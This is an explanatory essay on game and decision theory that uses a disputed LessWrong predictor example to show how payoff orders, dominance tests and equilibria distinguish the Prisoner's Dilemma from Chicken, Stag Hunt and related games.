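# Is a Game with a Predictor a Prisoner's Dilemma? How Payoffs Decide Which Game Is Being Played

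## A disputed example and the terms needed to judge it

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither acts selfishly than if both do. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked on puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation studying nuclear strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the name and the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. The game has since become the usual model of conflict between individual and collective interest, and people now apply its name to many situations in which two parties choose between a generous option and a greedy one.

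Some of those situations contain a predictor, meaning a player who forecasts the choice of another player (the predictee) and acts on the forecast. Philosophers and AI researchers like such stories because they challenge theories of rational choice. But a story can have a predictor and two options labelled "cooperate" and "defect" without being a Prisoner's Dilemma, because that depends on what the players receive. Gram_Stone's *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (December 2015), a post on the web forum LessWrong, contains a small example. Its readers disagreed about which game it was and whether the question was worth asking. Judging that disagreement requires a few terms from game theory and decision theory.

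### Payoff tables and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, the police have arrested Tanya and Cinque for robbing a bank and put them in separate cells. A prosecutor makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each cares much more about their own freedom than about the other's welfare.

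A payoff table condenses a story like this into numbers. One player, Row, picks a row; the other, Column, picks a column; neither knows the other's pick when choosing. The cell where the two picks meet holds two numbers, first what Row receives and then what Column receives. Higher is better, and the numbers are supposed to include everything the player cares about. If Tanya would feel guilty about betraying Cinque, the guilt is already in her number. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use this table for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating (C) corresponds to staying silent and defecting (D) to confessing:

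| | Column: C | Column: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row: D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs a player can get have conventional letters. T ("temptation") is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, here 3. R ("reward") is the payoff for mutual cooperation, here 2. P ("punishment") is the payoff for mutual defection, here 1. S ("sucker") is the payoff for cooperating against a defector, here 0. A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S for both players. The size of the gaps does not matter for this purpose.

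A player's best reply is the choice that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, so Row's best reply is to defect. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the best reply is again to defect. A choice is dominant when it has a higher payoff than the alternative whatever the other player does, and in this table defection is dominant for both players. A player with a dominant choice can ignore what the other is likely to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Row does not even need to know Column's payoffs to see that defecting is better.

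An equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, meaning that neither player could gain by changing only their own choice. The only equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is for both players to defect. If both cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, neither can gain by switching alone, but each receives 1 when both could have had 2 by cooperating. This seems to be what originally interested Flood and Dresher, because some theorists held that the equilibria of a game are its natural solutions, and in this game both players would be better off if they left the only equilibrium together.

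A prisoner's dilemma does not have to involve prisoners. In the encyclopedia's second story, Bill and Rose each own one cap. His is blue and hers is red, but each likes the other's colour better. Either of them would be happier with two caps than with one, and happier with a cap of the wrong colour than with no cap at all. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap. Each does better by keeping it, whatever the other does, yet both prefer swapping to not swapping. They rank the four outcomes the same way Tanya and Cinque do.

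The claim that defection is dominant applies to a one-shot game, which the players play only once. If Tanya and Cinque expected to face the same prosecutor every month, Cinque could punish a confession this month by confessing next month, and Tanya would have a reason to stay silent that is not in the table above.

### Newcomb's problem and two rules of choice

In Newcomb's problem, the best-known story with a predictor, only one player has anything visibly at stake. The problem is named after the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in 1969. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a compact version in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. A predictor sets out two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. The predictor has already predicted your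 choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted you would take that box alone. It has played this game hundreds of times and has never been wrong.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Each cell has a single entry because the story gives the chooser's winnings and is silent about what the predictor wants.

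In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, so it looks dominant. The expected payoffs, however, depend on the predictor's accuracy, p, which is the probability that the forecast is right given the choice actually made. The expected payoff is p × $1,000,000 for taking one box and (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 for taking both. At p = 0.9, that is $900,000 against $101,000. The two are equal at p = 0.5005, so on this calculation taking one box is better at any higher accuracy.

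These two ways of calculating correspond to two general rules. Evidential decision theory is the rule to choose the act with the best expected result given that one performs it. If I learn that I am taking one box, I learn that the million is probably there, so this rule favours taking one box. Causal decision theory is the rule to choose an act by its effects. Soares and Fallenstein describe a formal version that uses Judea Pearl's causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. One finds the act in the graph, cuts every arrow that leads into it, sets the act to each option in turn, and follows the remaining arrows forward to see what changes. In Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from the choice to the contents of the box. If q is the chance that the million is there, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 plus $1,000.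 Taking both is therefore worth more for any q, so causal decision theory favours it.

Philosophers have not settled the matter. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one. Critics of the causal rule object that, when the predictor is good, people who follow the rule get $1,000 while people who don't get a million. The philosopher David Lewis criticised the evidential rule as "an irrational policy of managing the news". Under that rule, an agent may perform an act because it would be a good sign, even when it does no good.

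Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a blackmail story. An AI system that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the system perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends the system a message asking for $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and the system will refuse. The message explains all this. A system that follows the evidential rule reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is one and it loses $150 million, so it pays. But paying does not affect whether there is a scandal. A system that pays gets the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. Its expected loss, including losses from the scandal, is about $100.2 million, compared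 with $0.6 million for a system that refuses.

So a predictor can make either rule look bad, depending on the details of the story. That is one reason to examine those details closely before drawing a lesson from the story.

### The number game

Soares and Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were looking for a rule that does better than both. They examine one candidate, updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent that follows UDT picks a plan that covers every observation it might make. When it compares plans, it counts everything that follows logically from its own algorithm's output, including what copies and simulations of it would do. The most precise version in the paper goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it searches for a proof that an available plan leads to that outcome, and it adopts the first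 plan for which it finds a proof.

They then give a game in which this goes wrong, and credit it to Vladimir Slepnev. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human cannot simulate the agent, and knows only that UDT is supposed to be a very powerful predictor. The human reasons that the agent will foresee a 9 and write 1, so 9 is safe, and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, which earns it $1. Writing 0 would earn it nothing, and so would any higher number, because the total would exceed 10.

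(Why not write 10? Because then the agent gets nothing whatever it does, and has no particular reason to write 0.)

The rules of the game don't favour the human. Any two numbers that add up to exactly 10 form an equilibrium, so $5 each or a split of 1 and 9 would be as much an equilibrium as 9 and 1. The human gets the larger share because they know the other player will predict and adapt. Soares and Fallenstein call the outcome "uncomfortable". The agent with the greater predictive power gets a ninth of what the "dumber" player gets, as if ignorance had given the human an "epistemic high ground" or the advantage of moving first. The agent's ability to predict its opponent seems to reduce its share, when one would expect that ability to help or at worst make no difference. This is awkward for a paper in search of an ideal decision procedure, because such a procedure should presumably not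 do worse by knowing more.

In the comments under Gram_Stone's post, one reader objected to the idea that the agent loses, since it ends the game a dollar better off than it began. Another thought the contrast between the players was false because the human correctly foresees that the agent will write 1, which makes both of them perfect predictors. Gram_Stone replied that the human has no general ability to predict. The inference from "I write 9" to "the other writes 1" would not hold if the same human faced an opponent who forecasts badly. The human knows one fact about the agent and reasons from it, while the agent can run through the human's whole thought process. That difference seems to me worth keeping in the vocabulary, so I would reserve "predictor" for the player who works out the other's particular choice and then responds to it.

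The game is older than the paper. Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it, listed it as "the stupid winner paradox" among the open problems of decision theory in a comment under his own post, *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010). He wrote that two superintelligent players with $10 to divide could presumably agree on $5 each, but that a human can demand $9 from a superintelligence and get it.

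A problem called "agent simulates predictor", which Gary Drescher had proposed in April of that year, was a separate item next to it on the list. In this unusual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modest computing power and relies on a general understanding of how the chooser reasons, without simulating it. The chooser is a UDT agent with enough computing power to simulate the predictor and learn the forecast. It then treats the forecast as settled and takes both boxes, because for any fixed forecast two boxes beat one by $1,000. The predictor can work this out from its general understanding, so it forecasts two boxes and leaves the opaque box empty. The chooser therefore collects $1,000, while a chooser that the predictor could trust to take one box would have collected the million.

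The two problems have the same structure, but the predictor in Drescher's problem is the weaker party, which reasons in general terms about a stronger opponent, while in the number game the human has that role and the predictor is the stronger party. Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the forum, replied to cousin_it that the two were the same problem and that neither was puzzling. He argued that the number game stipulates that the weak player is a rock with "$9" written on it, so nobody should be surprised if a clever player takes what the rock leaves over. Thirteen years later, Wei Dai replied in the same thread that the weak player is not a rock, because it arrives at 9 by reasoning that its opponent will simulate it, take its decision as given and play the best response, so it should demand $9. The predictor in Drescher's problem reasons in much the same way. Dai thought both problems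 were still open.

I think Dai's view is the better one, at least as a description of the story. Unlike a rock, which would write 9 against anybody, the human writes 9 because of who the opponent is, and would have to reconsider if the opponent were merely stubborn.

### The two-by-two version and the quarrel over its name

Gram_Stone wanted a version of the number game that people could compare with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in the hope that so well studied a game might throw some light on it. The post lowers the limit from 10 to 3. Each player writes a whole number from 0 to 3, and each receives that many dollars if the sum is 3 or less, and nothing otherwise. Two of the four numbers then drop out. Writing 0 never pays anything, so a player has no reason to prefer it to 1. And once nobody writes 0, writing 3 breaks the limit every time. What remains is a choice between 1 and 2. Call writing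 1 "cooperate" and writing 2 "defect", and the table is:

| | B: C (writes 1) | B: D (writes 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **A: C (writes 1)** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **A: D (writes 2)** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Player B predicts perfectly, and player A knows it. A reasons that if A cooperates, B will predict that and defect, leaving A with $1, but if A defects, B will predict that and cooperate, giving A $2. So A defects and B cooperates. A receives $2 and B receives $1, a smaller version of the 9-and-1 result. The post presents the game as a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly modified payoffs.

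A reader called roystgnr did not think the game was a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting improves your payoff whether or not the other player defects. In this game, if you are certain that the other player will defect, your best move is to cooperate. When the other player defects, Soares and Fallenstein's table for the Prisoner's Dilemma yields 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Gram_Stone's table reverses these payoffs. According to roystgnr, the standard two-player game that covers this case is Chicken, usually described as two drivers heading straight at each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and the worst result for both is that neither does.

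One participant soon replied that this correction belonged in a private message because it added nothing to the discussion. Another disagreed, arguing that if roystgnr was right, anyone looking for existing work on the problem should search under "Chicken", and if he was wrong, other readers could correct him. But the second participant also had a reservation about the new label. A driver who swerves in Chicken would prefer that the other driver swerve too, to save face, whereas a player who writes 1 in Gram_Stone's game gets a dollar either way and has no such preference.

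OrphanWilde took that reservation further, arguing that the game was closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma, but that with a perfect predictor it most resembled the Ultimatum Game. In that game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. OrphanWilde used the comparison to make the point that one can go on finding resemblances indefinitely, and that "endless debates over how to classify edge cases" do not advance the discussion. On this view, the example is interesting because the better predictor does worse, which is true whatever the game is called.

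By then the participants were also discussing games against God. One remarked that God loses if you play Chicken with him, because he sees that you will not swerve and has to swerve himself. OrphanWilde observed that God is usually supposed to be willing to punish defectors. Someone replied that if God values punishing them highly enough, his payoffs are different and the two of you are playing another game.

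## Testing for a dominant choice

roystgnr objected that cooperating is the best reply to a defector in Gram_Stone's game. Anyone who has the payoff table can check this with two subtractions. The check is simplest for symmetric games, in which both players face the same T, R, P and S.

### Two subtractions

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields T and cooperating yields R, so a player gains T − R by defecting. If the other player defects, defecting yields P and cooperating yields S, so the gain is P − S. Defection is dominant if both gains are positive. If R is also greater than P, so that both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

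Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016), in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, call T − R "greed", P − S "fear" and R − P the "value of exchange". These are only names for payoff differences, so a player with positive "fear" need not be afraid. Only the signs of the differences matter for dominance, but their sizes can matter for other questions. In computer simulations where players on a network copy their most successful neighbours, Kitts and colleagues found that greed and fear had quite different effects on how much cooperation survived.

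Why are two numbers enough? Let q be the probability that the other player cooperates, and assume that q is the same whatever this player does. The average gain from defecting is then

q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S).

If both differences are positive, this is positive for every q, so the player doesn't need to estimate q. If they have opposite signs, the better choice depends on q.

In Soares and Fallenstein's table for the Prisoner's Dilemma, T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Defecting gains 3 − 2 = 1 against a cooperator and 1 − 0 = 1 against a defector, and R exceeds P. In the two-by-two number game, T, R, P and S are 2, 1, 0 and 1. Defecting gains 2 − 1 = 1 against a cooperator but 0 − 1 = −1 against a defector. If the other player cooperates with probability q, the average gain from defecting is 2q − 1, so defecting is better only if q is greater than 1/2.

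roystgnr's objection is the second of these subtractions put into words. It is correct, and it is enough to show that the number game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. B's ability to predict does not enter into the calculation, so making B a better or worse predictor would not change the answer.

### The four sign patterns

Leaving out ties, the two gains can have four combinations of signs:

| T − R | P − S | Best reply | Game |
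|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | defect either way | Prisoner's Dilemma, if R > P |
| positive | negative | do the opposite of the other player | Chicken |
| negative | positive | do the same as the other player | Stag Hunt |
| negative | negative | cooperate either way | no dilemma |

The number game has the signs of Chicken. (The reader who said that a swerving driver also wants the other driver to swerve was talking about R > S, which neither subtraction measures.)

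The Stag Hunt takes its name from a story that goes back to Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can abandon the other and probably catch a hare. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's table, a hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag, 0 for hunting stag alone and 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does. If hunting stag counts as cooperating, defecting gains 3 − 4 = −1 against a cooperator and 3 − 0 = 3 against a defector. The average gain from defecting is 3 − 4q, where q is the probability that the other hunter cooperates, so a hunter should go after the stag only if q is more than 75%. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. *Risk-Dominant Equilibrium in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) describes the stag equilibrium as risky and the hare equilibrium as safe.

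When both gains from defecting are negative, cooperating is already in a player's own interest. Ito and Tanimoto (2018) call this the "Trivial" game in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*.

A story can move from one of these patterns to another even if its characters and options stay the same. *A single 'weight-lifting' game covers all kinds of games* (Yamamoto, Ito and colleagues, 2019) describes two people carrying a load. Each can lift (cooperate), which takes effort, or only pretend to lift (defect), which takes none. Both receive a reward if they succeed and pay a fine if they fail, and the chance of success depends on how many of them really lift.

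To see this in numbers, let success be worth 10 more than failure, let the effort cost 3, and suppose that the load never moves if nobody lifts. Someone who lifts gives up 3 and gets back 10 times whatever the lifting adds to the chance of success. The game then depends on how much the first lifter adds and how much a second one adds to that:

| First lifter adds | Second lifter adds | T | R | P | S | T − R | P − S | Game |
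|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 20 points | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 50 points | 10 points | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | Chicken |
| 10 points | 50 points | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 | Stag Hunt |
| 40 points | 40 points | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | Cooperation dominant |
| 10 points | 10 points | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 | Defection dominant, but R < P |

If one lifter can nearly do the job alone, each person hopes the other will lift, and the game is Chicken. If the load barely moves without two lifters, the game is a Stag Hunt. In the last row, the load is hardly worth carrying, so it is sensible for both people to pretend to lift.

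### Ties and unequal players

So far "dominant" has meant strictly dominant, which rules out a gain of exactly zero. A weakly dominant choice can have a gain of zero in some cases, as long as it never gives a lower payoff than the alternative and sometimes gives a higher one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls games "weak PDs" if they allow P = S or T = R but otherwise keep the payoff order of the Prisoner's Dilemma. It says that defecting still seems rational in these games and that mutual defection is still the only equilibrium.

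The claim about equilibrium is wrong when there is a tie. Let T be 3, R be 2, and P and S both be 0. If Row cooperates and Column defects, Row gets 0 and would still get 0 by switching, while Column would drop from 3 to 2. Neither can gain by switching, so this outcome is also an equilibrium. In this game, unlike in a strict Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who knows that the other will defect has no reason to prefer defecting.

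If the players have different payoffs, each needs their own pair of subtractions. Suppose defection is dominant for Row, but Column prefers to cooperate if Row cooperates and to defect if Row defects. Column has no dominant choice. But if Column knows Row's payoffs and knows that Row is rational, Column will expect Row to defect and will defect too. If both would have preferred mutual cooperation, they are no better off than Tanya and Cinque. The encyclopedia calls this a "common knowledge PD" because the argument now depends on what Column knows about Row.

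### Two ways of knowing the other player's choice

In stories about predictors, it matters a great deal whether a player knows the other's choice as a fixed fact or knows only that it depends in some way on the player's own.

David Hume described a case of the first kind in the eighteenth century. Two neighbours have corn that ripens a day apart, and each would profit from the other's help with the harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later has to help first. If he does, his neighbour already has the benefit and would only lose a day's labour by returning it. If he doesn't, his neighbour still has no reason to help him. He foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who sees the other's move learns which column of the payoff table they are in, but defecting is better in both columns.

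In the number game, a player's best reply depends on the other player's move. A player who sees a 2 should write 1, and a player who sees a 1 should write 2. A commenter under *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that the outcome would be the same if one player showed their move and left the room.

Suppose a player knows only that "if I cooperate, so will she, and if I defect, so will she". The player can't tell from this which column they are in. Each subtraction compares two cells in the same column, so the test assumes that switching rows doesn't change the column.

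That assumption can fail. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she is going to pass, studying is worth 1 and not studying is worth 5. If she is going to fail, studying is worth −8 and not studying is worth −2. Not studying is better in both cases, so it looks dominant. But she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and only a 20% chance if she doesn't, so her expected payoff is 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying. Comparing the payoffs case by case gives the wrong answer because her choice affects whether she passes.

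A table for voting can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a candidate has 25 supporters and needs 13 votes. If the columns are "enough of us vote" and "too few of us vote", staying at home saves a supporter some trouble in either column. But the supporter's own vote helps determine the column, so the columns should count only the other supporters who vote. When exactly 12 others vote, one more vote wins the election, so staying at home is not dominant.

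With a predictor, it is harder to say whether the table is flawed. Studying helps the student pass, whereas taking one box is only evidence about a forecast already made. Evidential decision theory accepts a dominance argument only if the probabilities of the columns don't change with the row, so it rejects the argument here. Causal decision theory requires only that the choice not causally influence the column, so it accepts the argument. According to the textbook, each side accuses the other of something like the student's mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry reports Howard Sobel's reply that the argument holds even if the forecast is certain to be right, because taking both boxes would still have paid more. Philosophers have the same dispute about a Prisoner's Dilemma between players who think alike.

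In one of the textbook's exercises, the predictor in Newcomb's problem threatens to show you what is in the opaque box before you choose, unless you pay £100,000. Evidential decision theory recommends paying. Once you saw the contents, they would be a fixed fact and the theory would recommend taking both boxes. A good predictor would have foreseen that and left the opaque box empty. With a predictor that is right 95% of the time, you can expect £51,000 if you look, and £850,000 if you pay not to look and then take one box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes whether or not you look, so on that theory there is no point in paying. The two theories therefore agree about what to do when the column is fixed and known, but disagree about whether a player who doesn't know the column may reason as if it were fixed.

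### Mistakes that give the wrong game

The words "cooperate" and "defect" don't determine which game is being played, though many people infer the game from them. The weight-lifting table uses the same two labels in every row, but each row is a different game. Swapping the labels can also change the test's result. In Soares and Fallenstein's table, a swap makes both gains −1 and "cooperation" dominant, although the players' situation is the same. A sensible convention is to call the option that both players would prefer both to choose "cooperate", as Gram_Stone's post does.

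Another common mistake is to test only one column. Against a cooperator, defecting gains 1 both in Soares and Fallenstein's table and in the number game, so the two games look alike if that is the only column tested. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) puts this more generally: the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken share R > P, R > S and T > R, and differ only in whether P or S is larger. Similarly, testing only against a defector can't distinguish the Prisoner's Dilemma from the Stag Hunt.

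These games are easy to mix up, even with the right definitions. In a passing remark, Kitts and colleagues describe the Stag Hunt as the game without fear and Snowdrift, another name for Chicken, as the game without greed. By their own definitions, the Stag Hunt is the game without greed and Snowdrift is the game without fear.

People also forget to check that R > P. In the last row of the weight-lifting table, defection is dominant, and mutual defection is also better for both players than mutual cooperation. Yamamoto and colleagues call this kind of game "trivial defection". Skipping the check can cause a worse error when the gains are scaled. Ito and Tanimoto divide each gain by R − P to compare the strength of different dilemmas, which keeps the signs of the gains the same as long as R > P. In the last row, R − P is −1, so gains of 2 and 2 become −2 and −2, and a reader who looks only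 at the signs will wrongly conclude that cooperation is dominant.

Some definitions add the condition 2R > T + S, which means that two players do better by both cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. Kitts and colleagues include it in their definition of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) requires it of every two-player social dilemma. It matters when the players meet repeatedly. If T, R, P and S are 10, 3, 1 and 0, players who take turns average 5 per round, compared with 3 if they always cooperate. But in a single round, defecting earns 7 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, and R exceeds P, so the one-shot game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma.

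The condition has some relevance to a single round. With these payoffs, if each player tossed a coin to decide, each would get 3.5 on average, more than the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a Prisoner's Dilemma "pure" if no such randomising can beat mutual cooperation for both players. But either player could still do better by defecting than by tossing the coin. The number game also fails the condition, since 2R is 2 and T + S is 3, but it fails to be a Prisoner's Dilemma for a different reason.

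Repetition has a larger effect than this condition suggests, because it changes the payoffs. Ito and Tanimoto work out totals for players who may meet again, where cooperators keep cooperating with each other but stop after a defection. With Soares and Fallenstein's table and a 60% chance of another round each time, two cooperators expect 5 in total, while a defector who meets a cooperator expects 4.5. Two defectors expect 2.5, and a cooperator who meets a defector expects 1.5. Defecting therefore loses 0.5 against a cooperator and gains 1 against a defector, so the repeated game is a Stag Hunt, even though each round on its own is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

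## Naming the game from the order of its payoffs

The signs of the two subtractions sort symmetric games into four groups, but some groups contain several games with different names. These games can be told apart by ranking each player's payoffs from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), regardless of the sizes of the gaps. Tanya's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 3, 2 and 1. Payoffs of 1,000, 12, 11 and −5 would get the same ranks, so a game with those payoffs in the same places would also be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

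### Counting the games

There are infinitely many payoff tables, but each player can rank four outcomes without ties in only 24 ways, so two players can rank them in 24 × 24 = 576 ways. Many of the resulting tables are the same game written differently, since swapping the rows or the columns only changes where the choices appear. Each game can be written in four such ways, which leaves 144 games. Ignoring which player is Row and which is Column leaves 78. Camilo Moore, Germano and Nagel (2026), in *Understanding Human Behavior via Similarity*, check this by counting back to 576, with eight tables for each of the 66 asymmetric games and four for each of the 12 symmetric games.

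Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer sorted the 78 games into ten categories in 1966. According to *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025), one category had a single member, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players have a dominant choice in 21 of the 78 games, but the Prisoner's Dilemma is the only one in which another outcome would be better for both players than the one those choices produce. This follows from the sign test, because two positive gains and R > P require the order T > R > P > S for each player.

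One player's order of payoffs is enough to name a symmetric game. Swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" exchanges T with S and R with P, so the convention that R is greater than P cuts the 24 possible orders to 12. The names below follow Bruns (2018), *From Tragedy to Win-win*, a paper about shared resources such as pastures and fisheries.

| Order of payoffs | Best reply | Name |
|---|---|---|
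| T > R > P > S | defect either way | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| T > R > S > P | do the opposite | Chicken |
| T > S > R > P | do the opposite | Battle |
| S > T > R > P | do the opposite | Hero |
| R > T > P > S | do the same | Stag Hunt |
| R > P > T > S | do the same | Assurance |
| R > P > S > T | do the same | Coordination |
| R > T > S > P | cooperate either way | Concord |
| R > S > T > P | cooperate either way | Harmony |
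| R > S > P > T | cooperate either way | Peace |
| S > R > T > P | cooperate either way | Compromise |
| S > R > P > T | cooperate either way | Deadlock |

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the only game in its group, so the sign test and the ranking always agree on it, provided R > P. Chicken has the same signs as Battle and Hero. In those two games, even a lone cooperator does better than under mutual cooperation, so a player who gives way has less reason for resentment. The weight-lifting game in which the load was hardly worth carrying is Deadlock with the labels swapped.

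These names are less standard than the payoff orders. Chicken is also called Hawk-Dove, and the forum post *Classifying games like the Prisoner’s Dilemma* lists it as the Farmer's Dilemma. Giving the order along with the name is safer. In an asymmetric game, each player has their own order, so both are needed.

### What the order leaves open

The order of each player's payoffs determines the player's best replies, whether either player has a dominant choice, which pairs of choices are equilibria, and whether both players would prefer some other outcome. Answering these questions only requires comparing each player's payoffs with that player's other payoffs, so there is no need to decide whether a year in prison is worse for Tanya than for Cinque.

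Any conclusion based on an average payoff depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* gives a Stag Hunt in which T = 3, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 1. Suppose a hunter thinks the other will make the same choice as he does with probability p. Hunting stag is then worth 4p + (1 − p) and hunting hare is worth 2p + 3(1 − p), so he should hunt stag if p is above 0.5. Changing the sizes of the payoffs can move this threshold even if their order stays the same. If the shared stag is worth 100 instead of 4, the threshold falls to 0.02. If the shared stag is still worth 4 but hunting stag alone is worth −100 instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 0.98.

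The sizes of the payoffs matter in the same way when the predictor is imperfect. In one game from *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017), the predictee's first option gives 3 if the predictor forecasts it correctly and 2 if not. The second gives 1 if forecast correctly and 4 if not. The first option is better if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5. Changing the 4 to a 9 keeps the payoffs in the same order but raises this threshold to about 0.78.

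Some writers want the name to reflect the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. *Classifying games like the Prisoner's Dilemma* also ranks the players' combined payoffs, which raises the number of symmetric games from 12 to 20. It proposes the name "Too Many Cooks" for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which 2R is less than T + S, so that taking turns defecting gives the players more than mutual cooperation does.

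The pattern of dominant choices doesn't determine how people will play. Camilo Moore and colleagues had each subject play all 78 games without feedback, from both sides where the sides differed, for a total of 144 choices. Among the 21 games where both players have a dominant choice, subjects played those of the Prisoner's Dilemma type differently, because enough of them chose the option that could lead to a fair and efficient result. If only dominance mattered, behaviour should have been similar in all 21.

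### Changing the payoffs changes the game

Small changes to Soares and Fallenstein's Prisoner's Dilemma are enough to turn it into other games:

| Change | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Mutual defection pays −1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 | Chicken |
| Defecting against a cooperator pays 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Stag Hunt |
| Every defection costs a fine of 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | Concord |

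Suppose the prosecutor withdraws the offer of early parole, so that two confessions now lead to the worst sentence. If Tanya expects Cinque to confess, she should now stay silent, because a payoff of 0 is better than −1. If she expects him to stay silent, she should still confess. Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. The only equilibria are the two outcomes in which only one player confesses, and each player wants to be the one who does.

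Suppose instead that the prosecutor keeps the parole offer but no longer lets a lone confessor go free. If confessing alone is worth only 1.5, Tanya should stay silent when she expects Cinque to. Mutual silence is now an equilibrium and the best outcome for both. But mutual confession is also an equilibrium, and a prisoner who doesn't trust the other will still confess.

A fine on every defection lowers T and P by the same amount. In the original table, defecting gains 1 against either choice, so any fine above 1 makes cooperation dominant, while a fine of 0.9 leaves the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. When the two gains differ, a fine can cancel one but not the other. With the payoffs 10, 3, 1 and 0 from the discussion of taking turns, the gains are 7 and 1. A fine of 2 changes T to 8 and P to −1, which makes the game Chicken.

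Bruns describes such changes as swaps of neighbouring ranks. Swapping the two lowest payoffs turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken, swapping the two highest turns it into a Stag Hunt, and making both swaps turns it into Concord. He says some game theorists find such solutions trivial, since changing the payoffs removes the problem they set out to study. But people who share a fishery often solve their problem by changing the payoffs.

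The outcome depends on whether the change applies to both players. If only Tanya has to pay the fine of 1.5, she stays silent whatever Cinque does, and he confesses. She gets 0 and he gets 3, whereas each would have got 1 without the fine. If instead only Cinque's payoff for mutual confession falls to −1, Tanya still has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma and confesses, but Cinque has those of Chicken, so he stays silent and gets 0. Bruns calls this mixed game Called Bluff. Its outcome is as lopsided as that of the number game, although neither player has any special ability to predict the other.

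### Ties and the number game

The two-by-two number game fits none of the 12 orders. Its payoffs are T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = 1, so its order is T > R = S > P. Ties like this are common. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* counts 726 two-by-two games when ties are allowed, and 648 of them have at least one tie.

The commenter gjm, writing under *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, called the game "not quite Chicken" because of the tie between R and S. The game would be Chicken if R were slightly larger than S, and Battle if S were slightly larger. Neither subtraction compares R with S, so anyone who only wants to know a player's best reply to a given choice can treat the number game as Chicken.

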